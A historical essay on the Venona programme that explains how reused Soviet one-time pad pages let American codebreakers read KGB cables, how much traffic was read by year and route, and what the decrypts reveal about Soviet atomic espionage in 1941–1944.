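# What the Venona decrypts and later archives show about the timing and scale of Soviet atomic espionage

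## What Venona is and how the Soviet cables came to be read

Venona was a secret American programme, which Britain later joined, to decrypt the telegrams that Soviet intelligence officers abroad exchanged with Moscow in the 1940s. The name was an arbitrary codeword that limited who could see the papers (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996). The programme ran from 1943 to 1980 and translated about 3,000 messages, many with large gaps. The US government began to publish the translations in 1995, starting with forty-nine messages on atomic espionage. Historians have since used them to work out when Soviet intelligence pursued the bomb and how many people helped it. A printing mistake in the Soviet Union determined which telegrams can be read today, regardless of their importance.

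### The bomb project and the two services

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb. The US Army took it over in the summer of 1942, and scientists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor that December. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. From the spring of 1943, a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The first test, Trinity, was on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

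Two Soviet services spied on the Anglo-American bomb project. The state security service was called the NKVD and then the NKGB during the war, but historians usually call it the KGB throughout. The GRU, the Red Army's intelligence arm, had its own agents and ciphers. The National Security Agency (NSA) estimated that in 1940 the GRU sent 992 messages from New York to Moscow and the KGB sent 335, but a year later the KGB had overtaken the GRU. Both services worked from "stations", which were offices inside Soviet consulates, trade missions and the TASS news agency. The KGB stations answered to the foreign intelligence headquarters in Moscow, known as the Centre, under Pavel Fitin. The KGB used the cover name ENORMOZ ("enormous") for both the bomb project and its effort to spy on it. Leonid Kvasnikov, a young engineer, ran that effort in New York.

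The stations had no secure line of their own for everyday use, so they sent their telegrams through commercial companies. Bulky material, including most of what agents handed over, went by diplomatic pouch. In one telegram, a station told Moscow that fifty-six rolls of film from a single agent were on their way by courier. Even a complete set of cables would therefore hold only a fraction of the stolen information, and would reveal more about people and arrangements than about physics.

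The US Army collected the telegrams long before it could read any. Until Pearl Harbor it intercepted them by radio or photographed them at the cable companies. After that, according to Hatch (2022), in *VENONA*, wartime censorship rules required the companies to hand over copies of every international cable, and one copy of each enciphered message went to the Army's codebreakers. Even so, Benson (1995), the agency's classified in-house history, describes large gaps in the collection from the end of January to the middle of May 1942, and shorter ones later that year.

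### The cipher

KGB clerks encrypted messages in two layers. For the first, the clerk used a codebook to replace each word or common phrase with a four-digit number. If a foreign name was not in the book, the clerk spelled it out with a "spell table", which gave numbers for single letters and letter combinations. The clerk then ran the digits together and split them into groups of five.

The second layer came from a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits with 60 five-digit groups on each page. The clerk added the pad's digits (the "key") to the coded digits one by one, dropping any carry, so that 7 plus 5 makes 2. Only Moscow was supposed to hold a matching pad. A clerk there subtracted the same digits and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook.

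If the key is truly random and never reused, this encryption is unbreakable. Any five transmitted digits could stand for any five digits of code, and an analyst has no way to prefer one reading over another. Even a stolen codebook doesn't help, because the key still hides the code numbers.

Suppose, however, that two clerks in different offices unknowingly hold copies of the same page. To keep the example short, let each word have a five-digit code group of its own. A clerk at the Soviet trade mission enciphers "tons", and a KGB clerk enciphers "agent":

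| Message | Code group | Pad group | Group as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: "tons" | 20417 | 58694 | 78001 |
| KGB: "agent" | 73052 | 58694 | 21646 |

The analyst sees only the last column. Subtracting the second sent group from the first, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 57465, the same result as subtracting the second code group from the first. The pad cancels out, leaving the difference between two code groups, which are not random.

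If the trade message is about cargo, the analyst can guess that the code group at that spot is 20417, meaning "tons". Subtracting 20417 from 78001 gives a pad group of 58694, and subtracting that from the KGB's 21646 leaves 73052. If 73052 keeps turning up in other stripped messages, the guess was probably right. A wrong guess of 31850 would have produced 84495, which might appear nowhere else. A single group proves little, so the guesses have to work across a whole stretch of the page.

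Soviet office habits helped the analysts. The Soviets sent long trade telegrams in parts, and each part opened with the previous part's number, which anyone could read on the outside of that telegram. Benson recounts that this gave the codebreakers four nearly certain code groups at the start of a message, and that the code for numerals had a regular pattern that let them check their results.

The system failed because Soviet clerks used some one-time pad pages more than once. Cecil Phillips, who worked on the problem from 1944, explains in Benson and Warner's volume that in early 1942 the KGB's own cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads, often under different page numbers. The clerks could not have noticed. Phillips says the reason for the duplication is unknown. Hatch thinks it was probably the pressure of the German advance on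 Moscow, which fits the date, but no Soviet document has been found to confirm this. The duplicates began to appear in traffic in mid-1942. Clerks had used most of them by the end of 1944, though on one circuit they remained in use until June 1948.

### How the Army found the flaw

Work on the Soviet telegrams began on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, a former girls' school in Virginia that housed the Army's codebreakers. The staff were Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, and Lieutenant Leonard Zubko. Accounts of the motive differ, but none of them involves a search for spies. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, write that Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence wanted to know whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Hitler. Hatch mentions worry about Soviet plans towards Japan. Benson, who had free access to the agency's archives, found no document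 recording the decision, and suspects it was prompted by a Japanese army message that Arlington Hall had translated three days before the start, which described the outward features of several Soviet cipher systems.

The project stopped within about two months, for reasons Benson could not establish, and resumed that spring. Grabeel and her colleagues sorted the telegrams by sender and receiver and found five systems. The largest carried trade messages, mostly lists of American supplies for the Soviet war effort. The other four belonged to Soviet diplomats, the KGB, the GRU and naval intelligence, but nobody at Arlington Hall knew that yet.

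In October 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, a scholar of cuneiform in peacetime, had the opening and closing groups of 10,000 trade messages run through punched-card machines. Two telegrams that open with the same stock words and use the same key will begin with the same cipher groups, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The machines found such pairs, showing that key pages had been reused. (Hatch dates this discovery to after the war, but Benson quotes weekly reports from the time.) The analysts never found a page used more than twice, which discouraged them because two messages on one key were generally thought too few to solve.

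A change in KGB procedure gave the codebreakers their next opening. The receiver of each message had to know which pad page to use, and from 1 May 1944 KGB clerks indicated this by sending the first group of the page in the clear, which exposed a piece of genuine key to anyone who intercepted the message. By November, Phillips, Genevieve Feinstein and Lucille Campbell had understood this, and their colleagues could check the exposed groups against a file of key they had already worked out from predictable trade messages. Within a few days they had several hundred duplicated pages. It is unclear why the KGB made the change in such a hurry. Elizabeth Bentley, a KGB courier who later went to the FBI, said that the White House aide Lauchlin Currie had let slip around that time that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet code. Benson thinks the two events could be connected but admits he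 cannot show it.

Removing the key left text that was still encoded with a codebook no American had seen. The linguist Meredith Gardner rebuilt the codebook by inferring the meanings of its numbers from where and how often they appeared. According to NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of Benson's history, he read his first phrase on 31 July 1946, a bit of English in a telegram from August 1944. In November he had perhaps 200 of the book's 10,000 values, and within a few years the total passed 8,400. On 13 December 1946 he read part of a message about the 1944 American presidential election, and on 20 December he read a list of leading atomic scientists that the New York station had sent on 2 December 1944.

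All this work concerned the codebook that the KGB introduced at the end of 1943. No one broke into the earlier codebook until Samuel Chew did in 1953 and 1954. Finnish troops had taken a half-burned copy of it from the Soviet consulate at Petsamo in 1941, and an American team had recovered that copy in Germany in 1945. The copy became useful after Chew's break. It played no part in the original break, although a popular story credits the whole success to captured codebooks.

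### Gaps and cover names

Analysts call a message "matched" when they have found a second use of its pad page. They can try to decrypt only matched text, and they may still fail. The published translations mark two sorts of gap. "Unrecovered" means that the text lies on a duplicated page and could in theory be read, but the analysts had too little material to do so. "Unrecoverable" means that they never had a duplicate to work with, so the text cannot be read. Because a long telegram used several pages, it can pass from readable to unreadable in the middle of a sentence. In the list of scientists, for example, Gardner's first version has the verb "enumerates" followed by the names, but the text before the verb is lost, so we can't tell who listed them. The share of messages that analysts managed to read also varies enormously by year and by route, meaning one sender and receiver pair in one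 direction.

The KGB gave cover names to its officers and agents, and also to places, institutions and public figures. President Roosevelt was KAPITAN. The codebreakers could follow a name from message to message, and the FBI did most of the identifying, by comparing the details with its files and then investigating. Sometimes a telegram included the real name, as did the one about recruiting the young physicist Theodore Hall, whom later telegrams call MLAD ("youngster"). Gardner knew by 1947 that ANTENNA and LIBERAL were one man and that his wife was called Ethel, was 29 and had been married for five years, but the FBI did not identify him as Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer, until 1950. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the project from Britain, was identified as CHARLES and REST because one message quoted a scientific paper of his.

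Some of these identifications are more certain than others. NSA's *Venona*, the second volume of Benson's history, notes that footnotes often say "possibly" or "probably", that analysts did not always go back to correct them, and that most of the cover names were never identified. The KGB also reused cover names. BUMBLEBEE was David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, but in a telegram of October 1944 it was the columnist Walter Lippmann. The printed footnote to that telegram named Greenglass until someone corrected it by hand. Benson's volumes open with a warning that the appearance of a name in the traffic does not prove that the person was working for the Soviets.

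### From the first readings to publication

The decrypts came too late to stop any wartime spying. When Gardner read the list of scientists, the telegram was two years old and the war had been over for sixteen months. Benson writes that the Americans and British read every message long after it was sent, except for those on the line between Canberra and Moscow.

Clarke told the FBI about the break around September 1947. (Benson and Warner's narrative says 1948, but their chronology and NSA's both give 1947.) The British joined in 1948, and that October the FBI agent Robert Lamphere began full-time liaison with Gardner. The Army insisted that the decrypts stay out of court, so the FBI had to use them as leads and find its evidence elsewhere. The FBI identified Fuchs in September 1949, the month President Truman announced the Soviet bomb test.

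The Soviets knew about the programme well before the American public did. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section from 1945, and Kim Philby, the British liaison officer in Washington and also a Soviet agent, received translations from 1949. They could warn the KGB that its people were in danger, but the Americans already had copies of the old telegrams.

Analysts kept working on the same messages for three more decades, largely because the FBI, the CIA and the British still hoped to identify more agents. NSA closed the programme on 1 October 1980. The CIA's director, John Deutch, released the first translations on 11 July 1995, at a ceremony where NSA's deputy director, Crowell, gave the speech published as *Remembrances of VENONA* (1995). Five further releases followed, and by August 1996 about 2,900 messages were public. NSA published only the last and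 best version of each translation, so it is hard to tell from the published set what the analysts knew in any given year.

Starting in 1991, Benson, a career officer in NSA's security department, wrote his three-volume history with Phillips's help for readers with top-secret clearance. NSA has since released it in parts, with passages blacked out. Stamps on the pages give release dates of February 2004 and September 2006, and the web address of the copy now online suggests a date of September 2024. The redactions include several consecutive pages on the work of 1944.

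## How much of the traffic was read, by year, service and route

Benson's history also includes a count of the KGB's American telegrams. Benson and Phillips compiled it from the message logs, and it lists how many telegrams each station sent and how many were copied, matched and translated. "Sent" is their estimate of what a station transmitted. "Copied" telegrams are those the Army obtained and kept. "Matched" telegrams are those for which analysts found a duplicate pad page. "Translated" telegrams yielded enough text to issue, which could mean nearly the whole telegram or a few words among hundreds of unreadable groups.

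These are the figures for KGB New York to Moscow, the route that carried most of the readable messages about the bomb:

| Year | Sent (estimate) | Copied | Matched | Translated | Share of sent | Share of copied | Share of matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–41 | over 1,000 | few | almost none | 1 | about 0.1% or less | – | – |
| 1942 | 1,277 | 496 | very few | 23 | 1.8% | 4.6% | – |
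| 1943 | 1,356 | 1,007 | 479 | 205 | 15% | 20% | 43% |
| 1944 | 860 | practically all | 601 | 418 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | no figure | 87 | 51 | 4.2% | – | 58.6% |

Messages dropped out at each stage for a different reason. Some were never copied because American collection was incomplete. Arlington Hall had fewer than four in ten of the New York KGB's telegrams for 1942, but for 1944 it had 97.5% of all Soviet diplomatic traffic from New York to Moscow, and Benson treats the KGB's part of that as complete. The number of copied messages that could be matched depended on how many duplicate pages the KGB's clerks happened to use. An NSA monograph enclosed with Crowell's *Note to DCI* (1995), a letter to the head of the CIA, attributes the poor result for 1942 to the scarcity of duplicates in that year's messages.

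The codebook explains much of the last gap, between messages matched and messages translated. The one in use through 1943 was harder to reconstruct than its successor, and analysts translated 43% of the matched messages from 1943, compared with almost 70% of those from 1944. They still got some information from many of the others. Benson mentions matched messages that went unpublished because so little of the text could be read, although analysts logged them and noted any cover names.

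The yearly figure for 1943 also obscures a peak from May to July. Analysts translated 31 messages from May, 78 from June and 56 from July, or 165 of the year's 205. They translated none from January, one each from February, March and April, and 34 from the last five months. (Benson's monthly figures add up to 202, three short of his total.) About half of the 51 translated messages from 1945 date from January. The translations therefore give historians a fairly good view of this route in the early summer of 1943 and from 1944 to the first weeks of 1945, but very little outside those periods.

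### Which percentage to use

The codebreakers read 15%, 20% or 43% of the New York KGB's 1943 messages, depending on which messages are counted. The 43% figure covers only matched messages and is the best measure of the codebreakers' skill, since nobody could have read an unmatched one. Benson wonders whether it is "fair" to count the messages of 1941 at all, because they could not be matched. Counting them would be unfair to the codebreakers, but a 1941 telegram about uranium is lost to historians whether the obstacle was a missing copy, a properly used pad or an unsolved codebook. Below, "coverage" means the share of messages sent, because that is the right measure for judging what the cables leave out.

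Much of the disagreement over how well Venona worked comes down to which messages are counted. Peter Wright, a former officer of MI5, the British security service, wrote in his 1987 memoir *Spycatcher* that less than 1% of the traffic was read. Benson calls this seriously misleading for the routes between the United States and Moscow, and thinks Venona is best judged on the years and routes that had duplicates. The Venona collection at NSA holds 700,000 messages, according to Benson's first volume, and 3,000 translations would be 0.4% of them. Most of these messages, however, are trade and consular traffic, which analysts rarely translated. Benson concedes that Wright's figure is close to correct for one important route, KGB Washington to Moscow.

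NSA's public brochure *The Venona Story* gives translation rates of 1.8% for 1942, 15% for 1943, 49% for 1944 and 1.5% for 1945. People often repeat these as one series, but the first three are for New York and the last is for Washington. New York's rate in 1945 was 4.2%. For the two stations together, analysts translated 87 of the 3,537 messages sent that year, or about 2.5%.

These rates are less exact than their decimal places suggest, because the number of telegrams sent is an estimate. All the Soviet offices in a city shared one series of numbers on the outside of their telegrams, so a KGB telegram numbered 850 might follow one from the consulate and precede one from the GRU. A GRU telegram from New York dated 28 September 1943 has the number 1579 on the outside and the GRU's own number, 243, on the inside. *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a long critique of the Venona literature on the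 intelligence history website Coldspur, argues that the volume of traffic is fairly easy to work out because the numbering restarted every January in each direction. This method gives a total for the route, but dividing that total among the services also requires an estimate of each one's share.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as one message. A single numbered telegram could hold several messages on unrelated subjects, some readable and some not, and a few early translations combined several telegrams. Geoffrey Sudbury, a British veteran of the programme, thought that matched pad pages were the only proper unit. Benson counted messages because most readers would want a success rate they could understand.

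His figures are hard to check against the published translations. When Coldspur examined NSA's online index in late 2025, the index listed about 1,500 documents in alphabetical order and stopped at titles beginning with "Moscow". The overall total has also changed. NSA's early brochures gave 2,200 translations, but NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #5* explains that this count had overlooked some traffic outside the United States. More than 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 translations concern Europe, Latin America and Australia, including over 450 from Stockholm.

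### The other routes

Most of the KGB figures below come from Benson's history. The others come mainly from the fifth monograph and from NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #4*, which covers San Francisco, Mexico City and the GRU.

| Service and route | What analysts translated |
|---|---|
| KGB, Moscow to New York | 18 from 1942, 4 from 1943, 2 from 1944, 68 from 1945 |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow | None of 17 sent in 1943 or 410 sent in 1944; 36 of 2,338 sent in 1945 |
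| KGB, San Francisco to Moscow | None of about 125 sent in 1941–42; 24 from 1943, 96 from 1944, 82 from 1945, 24 from 1946 |
| KGB, Moscow to San Francisco | 27, all from the later part of 1944 |
| KGB, Los Angeles | None of a small volume |
| KGB, Mexico City, both directions | Fewer than half of about 970 sent in 1943–45 |
| KGB, London, both directions | A small set from one week of September 1945, mostly from Moscow |
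| GRU, New York | About 50, from 1943; hundreds unread |
| GRU, Washington | About 50 of several thousand sent in 1941–45 |
| Naval GRU, Washington to Moscow | About 200 of 400 sent in 1943; few from other years |
| GRU, London | About 260, from 1940–41 and 1945–47 |

The first row is important despite its small numbers, because it covers the route that carried the Centre's instructions to New York. Analysts could read about half of what New York sent Moscow in 1944, but only two of the telegrams Moscow sent back. Of the 68 they could read from 1945, 49 date from March and April. For most of the war, therefore, the cables show what the Centre wanted from New York only where the station's replies reveal it. Those replies often cite the telegram they answer, but the translators could only note that they did not have it.

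On 12 September 1943 the Centre sent every KGB station in the world an order on how to handle sources inside national Communist parties, now that Stalin had dissolved the Comintern, through which Moscow had directed those parties. According to Crowell's enclosure, analysts could decrypt only the copy sent to Canberra. Without that copy, Venona would have held no trace of the order.

New York handled the capital's espionage traffic until late 1943. In 1945 the Washington station sent about twice as many messages as New York, but by then the duplicate key pages were running out. The 36 translations come from short periods in March and June of that year, according to NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #3*. Seven of them, with serial numbers between 1788 and 1826, concern Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was spying for the KGB. The same range includes number 1822, the telegram at the centre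 of the dispute over Alger Hiss, the State Department official accused of spying. If analysts had read Washington's telegrams at random, seven out of 36 would suggest that Maclean's material made up about a fifth of the station's 1945 traffic, or some 450 telegrams. It seems much more likely that the readable telegrams happened to include a few days when the station was busy with him.

Almost all of the KGB's London traffic is missing. One of the few surviving telegrams, dated 16 September 1945, praises an agent called TINA for information on the atomic bomb. The readable GRU traffic from London includes a telegram of August 1941 about Klaus Fuchs and the bomb, but there is then a gap until 1945. The London cables therefore cannot show what either service learned about the British side of the project from 1942 to 1944.

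The GRU's American cables are also a poor guide, so any estimate of how many atomic sources it had in America must rest mostly on other evidence. The fifty or so translations from New York deal with espionage, but those from Washington cover routine business such as a military attaché's visits to defence factories. Benson explains that the Washington GRU used two series of pads in 1943 and that nobody has read the messages sent with the second, which he guesses were about espionage. Within military intelligence, the highest proportion of messages read was from the Naval GRU in Washington, the junior service, whose cipher also carried messages for weather staff and convoy officers.

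### What never went by cable

The couriers who took stolen documents to Moscow also carried letters and reports, so even if every telegram had been read, much of what the stations and the Centre wrote to each other would be missing. The telegrams refer repeatedly to these letters and reports. In July 1945, a KGB officer on the West Coast reported that he had penetrated an émigré group in Seattle, said a man named Mukhin was bringing the details and his proposals, and asked Moscow to telegraph its decision. A telegram from the Centre to London in September 1945 discusses politicians "mentioned in your letter", which is not in Venona.

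A long list of questions for a physicist, like a technical report, would have been better suited to courier than to telegraph. So a lack of science in the cables is weak evidence that the KGB was getting little of it. A lack of references to people and arrangements would be stronger evidence, provided that analysts could read enough of the traffic.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that the New York station sent 20 cables about the atomic project in 1942. The codebreakers translated 1.8% of that year's messages. If every message was equally likely to be translated, each atomic cable had a 98.2% chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all 20 was 0.982²⁰, or about 70%. In general, if analysts read a share *p* of the traffic and a station sent *n* cables on a subject, the chance that they read none of those cables is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

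The same sum for other years and for Washington gives very different answers:

| Route to Moscow and year | Coverage | Chance of silence if 5 atomic cables sent | Chance of silence if 20 sent | Average number read out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8% | 91% | 70% | 0.4 |
| New York, 1943 | 15% | 44% | 4% | 3.0 |
| New York, 1944 | 48.6% | 4% | about 2 in a million | 9.7 |
| New York, 1945 | 4.2% | 80% | 42% | 0.9 |
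| Washington, 1945 | 1.5% | 93% | 73% | 0.3 |

New York would have had to send about 165 atomic cables in 1942, or one in eight of all its telegrams that year, for analysts to have a 95% chance of reading at least one. In 1944, five would have been enough. The last column also shows that if a station had sent a steady 20 atomic cables a year, its atomic work would seem almost absent in 1942, very active by 1944 and much reduced in 1945. A rise in readable messages therefore cannot by itself show when Soviet effort increased.

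These figures are calculated as if analysts read messages at random, but readable messages came in clusters, because clerks worked through each pad in order and some pads had many duplicate pages while others had none. If New York sent its telegrams at an even pace in 1943, analysts translated nearly half of those from May to July and about 4% of the rest, for an average of 15% over the year. Twenty atomic cables spread evenly over the year would have had a 2% chance of all going unread. If all 20 had gone out in the other nine months, the chance would have been about 45%. Applying the 15% average to all 20 gives 4%, which can be too high or too low depending on when the station sent the cables. Analysts had no chance of reading cables sent during the weeks of early 1942 when the Army collected nothing.

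Partial translations make silence more likely than the table suggests, since the atomic passage may be in a gap. The GRU telegram of 28 September 1943, for example, mentions someone from the State Department "by the name of HISS" and then breaks off for 121 unrecoverable groups. Long reports also went out as several consecutive telegrams, which analysts tended to read or lose together, so 20 telegrams might give only five or six independent chances. But the analysts went over the most important material exhaustively, which may have improved the odds of reading an atomic message if it was matched. The 70% figure is therefore only a rough guide to 1942, but it would have to be enormously wrong for that year's silence to be good evidence that New York was ignoring the bomb.

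Analysts translated 226 telegrams from San Francisco to Moscow, and NSA finds only one, from November 1945, that obviously refers to atomic espionage. Other sources confirm that such spying took place on the West Coast in at least 1942 and 1943. NSA suggests that it may have ended there before the readable messages begin, and notes that the Los Angeles traffic is entirely unread. Benson would have expected that traffic to mention two people who are missing from the rest of Venona. They are Steve Nelson, a Communist who worked with the KGB, and Haakon Chevalier, who he writes tried to recruit J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. The lack of evidence in the decrypts is therefore known to be misleading for 1942 and 1943, but it may reflect a real absence of atomic spying in 1944, when much of the San Francisco traffic was read.

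Benson is more confident about people than about subjects. He thinks coverage of New York and San Francisco in 1944 was so good that the analysts probably found almost all the cover names in use, and he assumes that most New York spies of 1942 would have been even busier two years later. His confidence is reasonable for busy agents, since someone mentioned in five New York telegrams in 1944 had only about a 4% chance of appearing in none that were read. That chance was 14% for someone mentioned in three telegrams and slightly more than half for someone mentioned in one. But most of the unidentified American cover names appear three times or fewer in the readable traffic, so there were probably others that never appear. A source who helped the KGB in 1942 but had lost access or broken off contact by 1944 could also be missing from that year's traffic, which is the best of the record.

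## What the decrypted cables say about the atomic bomb

Fewer than forty of the readable telegrams deal with the bomb project or the agents who spied on it. Most are KGB messages sent from New York in 1944, and most are about people, including who had met whom, who was willing to help and who wanted money. Benson quotes nearly all of these telegrams in one chapter of his history, many in full, and notes how many code groups are missing at each gap.

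### How to read a telegram with gaps

On 11 February 1944 the New York station sent Fitin a telegram numbered 212. The final translation, reproduced in Wilson Center's *New York KGB Station – Moscow Center Cables, 1944* (2010), comes down to this:

| Part of the telegram | Text or gap |
|---|---|
| Opening | "report from FOGEL on the work on ENORMOUS" |
| First gap | 163 groups unrecovered |
| Middle | A figure, 80 or 800, then "pounds for the neutralisation of weak" |
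| Second gap | 305 groups unrecoverable |

A "group" is one number from the codebook. Analysts read about 20 groups of this telegram and could not read 468. A pad page held 300 digits, enough to encipher 75 four-digit code numbers, so the second gap covers roughly four unmatched pages. Several other telegrams open with a gap of exactly 75 groups, presumably because the first page the clerk used had no duplicate.

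The translators marked the last digit of the figure as doubtful, which is why it could be 80 or 800. They issued this version in December 1973, almost thirty years after the telegram, and their footnote still calls FOGEL unidentified. (Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) lists him as Russell McNutt, on the strength of notes from KGB files.)

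We can conclude from this that an agent called FOGEL had reported on the project by early February 1944, and that the station thought his report worth several hundred groups of telegraph traffic. The details of what he knew are lost, so we can't tell whether the "weak" substance was an acid or something else, or whether the report was any good.

### The first cables, 1941 and 1943

The oldest atomic telegram in Venona came from the GRU in London. On 10 August 1941 the station's chief, Ivan Sklyarov, reported that one of his officers had met Klaus Fuchs two days before. The translation in CIA's *Selected Venona Messages* has fragments about Birmingham, something due in three months, material that would then go to Canada for industrial production, Professor Heisenberg in Leipzig, and a quantity of dynamite in tons. The legible text doesn't mention uranium or atoms, and the translators labeled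 it only a "probable" reference to atomic energy. But Fuchs was doing uranium research in Birmingham at the time, and it is hard to think of another subject that would connect these fragments.

Nothing comparable survives on the American routes for almost two years. On 21 June 1943, New York reported on a meeting held in Washington a week earlier. A source called KVANT ("quantum") had gone by arrangement to see the Soviet ambassador's deputy, who spoke with him briefly and handed him over to a KGB officer. KVANT said that his materials were valuable and that he expected a financial reward, and the KGB gave him 300 dollars. About 76 code groups are missing, along with the names of the sender and the addressee. The telegram is good evidence that KVANT asked for money and received it, but its legible text does not mention the bomb project.

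The connection comes from a three-part telegram that New York sent over the next two days. It opens as information from KVANT, translated from English, and describes a way of separating ENORMOZ, here meaning uranium, by repeatedly vaporising the solid and quickly condensing it. More than 300 groups are missing, but the remaining text includes the only formula in Venona, which uses *x*/(1 − *x*) and a quantity defined as the number of light molecules divided by the total. If *x* is that quantity, *x*/(1 − *x*) is the ratio of light molecules to heavy ones. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the light isotope needed for a bomb, so the ratio starts at about 0.007 and each round of distillation has to raise it a little.

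Benson thinks the KGB officers in Washington were very excited by this document, since they telegraphed it instead of photographing it for the pouch. They may have been, but the timing of the next courier could also explain the choice. The cover name ENORMOZ is more useful for dating the espionage. The New York station used it with no legible explanation, as if Moscow already knew what it meant, so the effort was probably under way before the first readable telegram about it.

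KVANT appears only once more in the readable traffic, in a telegram of 27 August 1943 that is missing its first 75 groups and at least 55 others. In it, New York referred to its own message of 22 June, which contained KVANT's information on ENORMOZ.

The decrypted GRU cables from New York contain one paragraph on atomic research. On 12 August 1943 Pavel Mikhailov, who ran the GRU station there, told his director about large-scale experimental work for the War Department at "Radiation Laboratories" in Sacramento, California. (The Radiation Laboratory was in Berkeley.) He said the GRU could approach a "progressive" professor who worked there through a Communist named Pinsky. NSA has withheld the professor's name, and another 24 code groups are unrecoverable. Mikhailov had a lead and a possible go-between, but no information from inside the laboratory. Benson calls this the only GRU reference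 to atomic energy in Venona, but the London telegram of 1941 is another.

The atomic paragraph was also a small part of Mikhailov's correspondence. It is in the same telegram as news that a GRU agent had been elected to the Canadian parliament. In his other telegrams from those two days, collected in the Wilson Center's *Venona GRU U.S. Cables* (2010), Mikhailov listed the cargoes of 32 ships, promised a description of a 75-millimetre aircraft gun, and asked for instructions about a man who had worked in explosives factories.

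### Fuchs and FOGEL in 1944

The next readable atomic telegram, one of the most informative, is a personal message from Kvasnikov to Fitin dated 9 February 1944. Kvasnikov reported that Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a KGB courier, had met Fuchs four days earlier, after a detailed briefing by Kvasnikov's officers. Fuchs was pleasant but cautious, and Gold came away satisfied that Fuchs knew whom he was working for. Fuchs said the whole operation amounted to working out how to separate uranium isotopes, and that the Americans were pursuing two methods. One was the "electron" method of the physicist Ernest Lawrence. The description of the other falls in a gap of 71 groups, and the text resumes with a combination that used diffusion for the first stage of separation and Lawrence's method for the last. A further 46 groups are missing near the end.

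This telegram shows that the KGB had a source inside the British mission who was discussing current technical choices. It also contains mistakes and is a fairly misleading guide to how the project was organised. Kvasnikov wrote that Fuchs had arrived in September, though he actually came in December, and named Ben Smith, a British politician, as head of the British group. Smith was the minister in Washington for supply, and James Chadwick led the scientists. The legible text does not mention General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project.

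In May and June most of the news from Fuchs was about quarrels between the British and the Americans. Stepan Apresyan, the head of the New York station, reported on 8 May that the British commission was getting nowhere because the Americans would not share secrets. Fuchs would be offered a choice between going home and working at a special "laboratory-camp". By 15 June relations had worsened. The Americans had told the British that building a separation plant in Britain would go against the spirit of their agreement, and Fuchs expected to leave in a month or six weeks.

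According to the same telegram, he had handed over the third part of a report numbered MSN-12, on fluctuations in a stream, which is relevant to the diffusion method. A third part implies two earlier ones, but no readable telegram mentions them. The next day Apresyan told Fitin that two secret plans of the layout of an ENORMOZ plant, received from FOGEL, had gone out in the same pouch as secret material on American aircraft. These two telegrams are the firmest evidence of access from the first half of 1944, because each refers to specific documents the station had obtained. The documents went to Moscow by courier, so their quality can't be judged from the decrypts.

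Apresyan also looked for new sources through the American Communist Party. On 4 May he described a plan involving the wife of a Chicago party official, who had been meeting someone called RAMSAY on the party's instructions. Benson thinks RAMSAY could be Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos. Under the plan, Bernard Schuster, the KGB's contact with the party, would get a letter of introduction so that a KGB agent could meet RAMSAY. The station was still discussing the plan in January 1945, and the Centre was still asking about it in March. No readable telegram contains information from RAMSAY, who may never have known that the KGB was interested in him.

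In late July Apresyan proposed paying Fuchs 500 dollars for half a year of valuable work, and the Centre agreed, but the money did not reach him that summer. On 29 August Apresyan explained that Fuchs had failed to appear on 5 August, that Gold had missed the next meeting, and that Fuchs had missed the one after that. When Gold checked at Fuchs's apartment, someone told him that Fuchs had left for Britain. Gold then went to see Fuchs's sister, but most of what she said is missing from the decrypt because 67 code groups could not be recovered. Fuchs had gone to Los Alamos. He had warned the KGB in May that he might go to the "camp", but the station lost track of its best-placed atomic source just as he entered the laboratory that was designing the bomb. Two more telegrams that autumn concern the sister.

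In a garbled telegram of 27 June, someone, apparently Gold, wonders why his monthly 100 dollars had stopped, and in December he wanted 2,000 dollars to set up a laboratory as cover. These are small sums, and KVANT is the only source in the atomic telegrams who demands payment for information. The station proposed paying Fuchs, so the proposal isn't evidence of why he was spying.

### The way into Los Alamos

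Julius Rosenberg's group supplied the KGB with radio, radar and aircraft secrets before he became involved with the bomb. On 21 September 1944 the KGB's New York station reported that he and his wife, Ethel, were recommending Ruth Greenglass, the 21-year-old wife of Ethel's brother David, "with a safe flat in view". After a gap of 15 code groups, the station added that David had been called up and was working at the ENORMOZ plant in Santa Fe, New Mexico. It described him as a mechanical engineer, which overstated his qualifications. In this first readable mention of the Greenglasses, the station seems to have started by looking for a meeting place and brought up the laboratory while describing the family. Elsewhere in the telegram, it asked permission to seek leads among people working on the project through Rosenberg and the party.

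By November the aim was to recruit David Greenglass. On 3 November the station referred to two earlier telegrams from the Centre, neither of which survives, about approaches to the couple. The translators warned that a verb missing from the station's message could be negative, so the station may have been reporting that no approach had been made. In a clearer telegram on 14 November, Kvasnikov reported that Ruth had agreed to help bring her husband in "with a view to ENORMOZ" and would leave on 22 November for the area of Camp 2, the cover name for Los Alamos. Rosenberg would brief her twice before she left.

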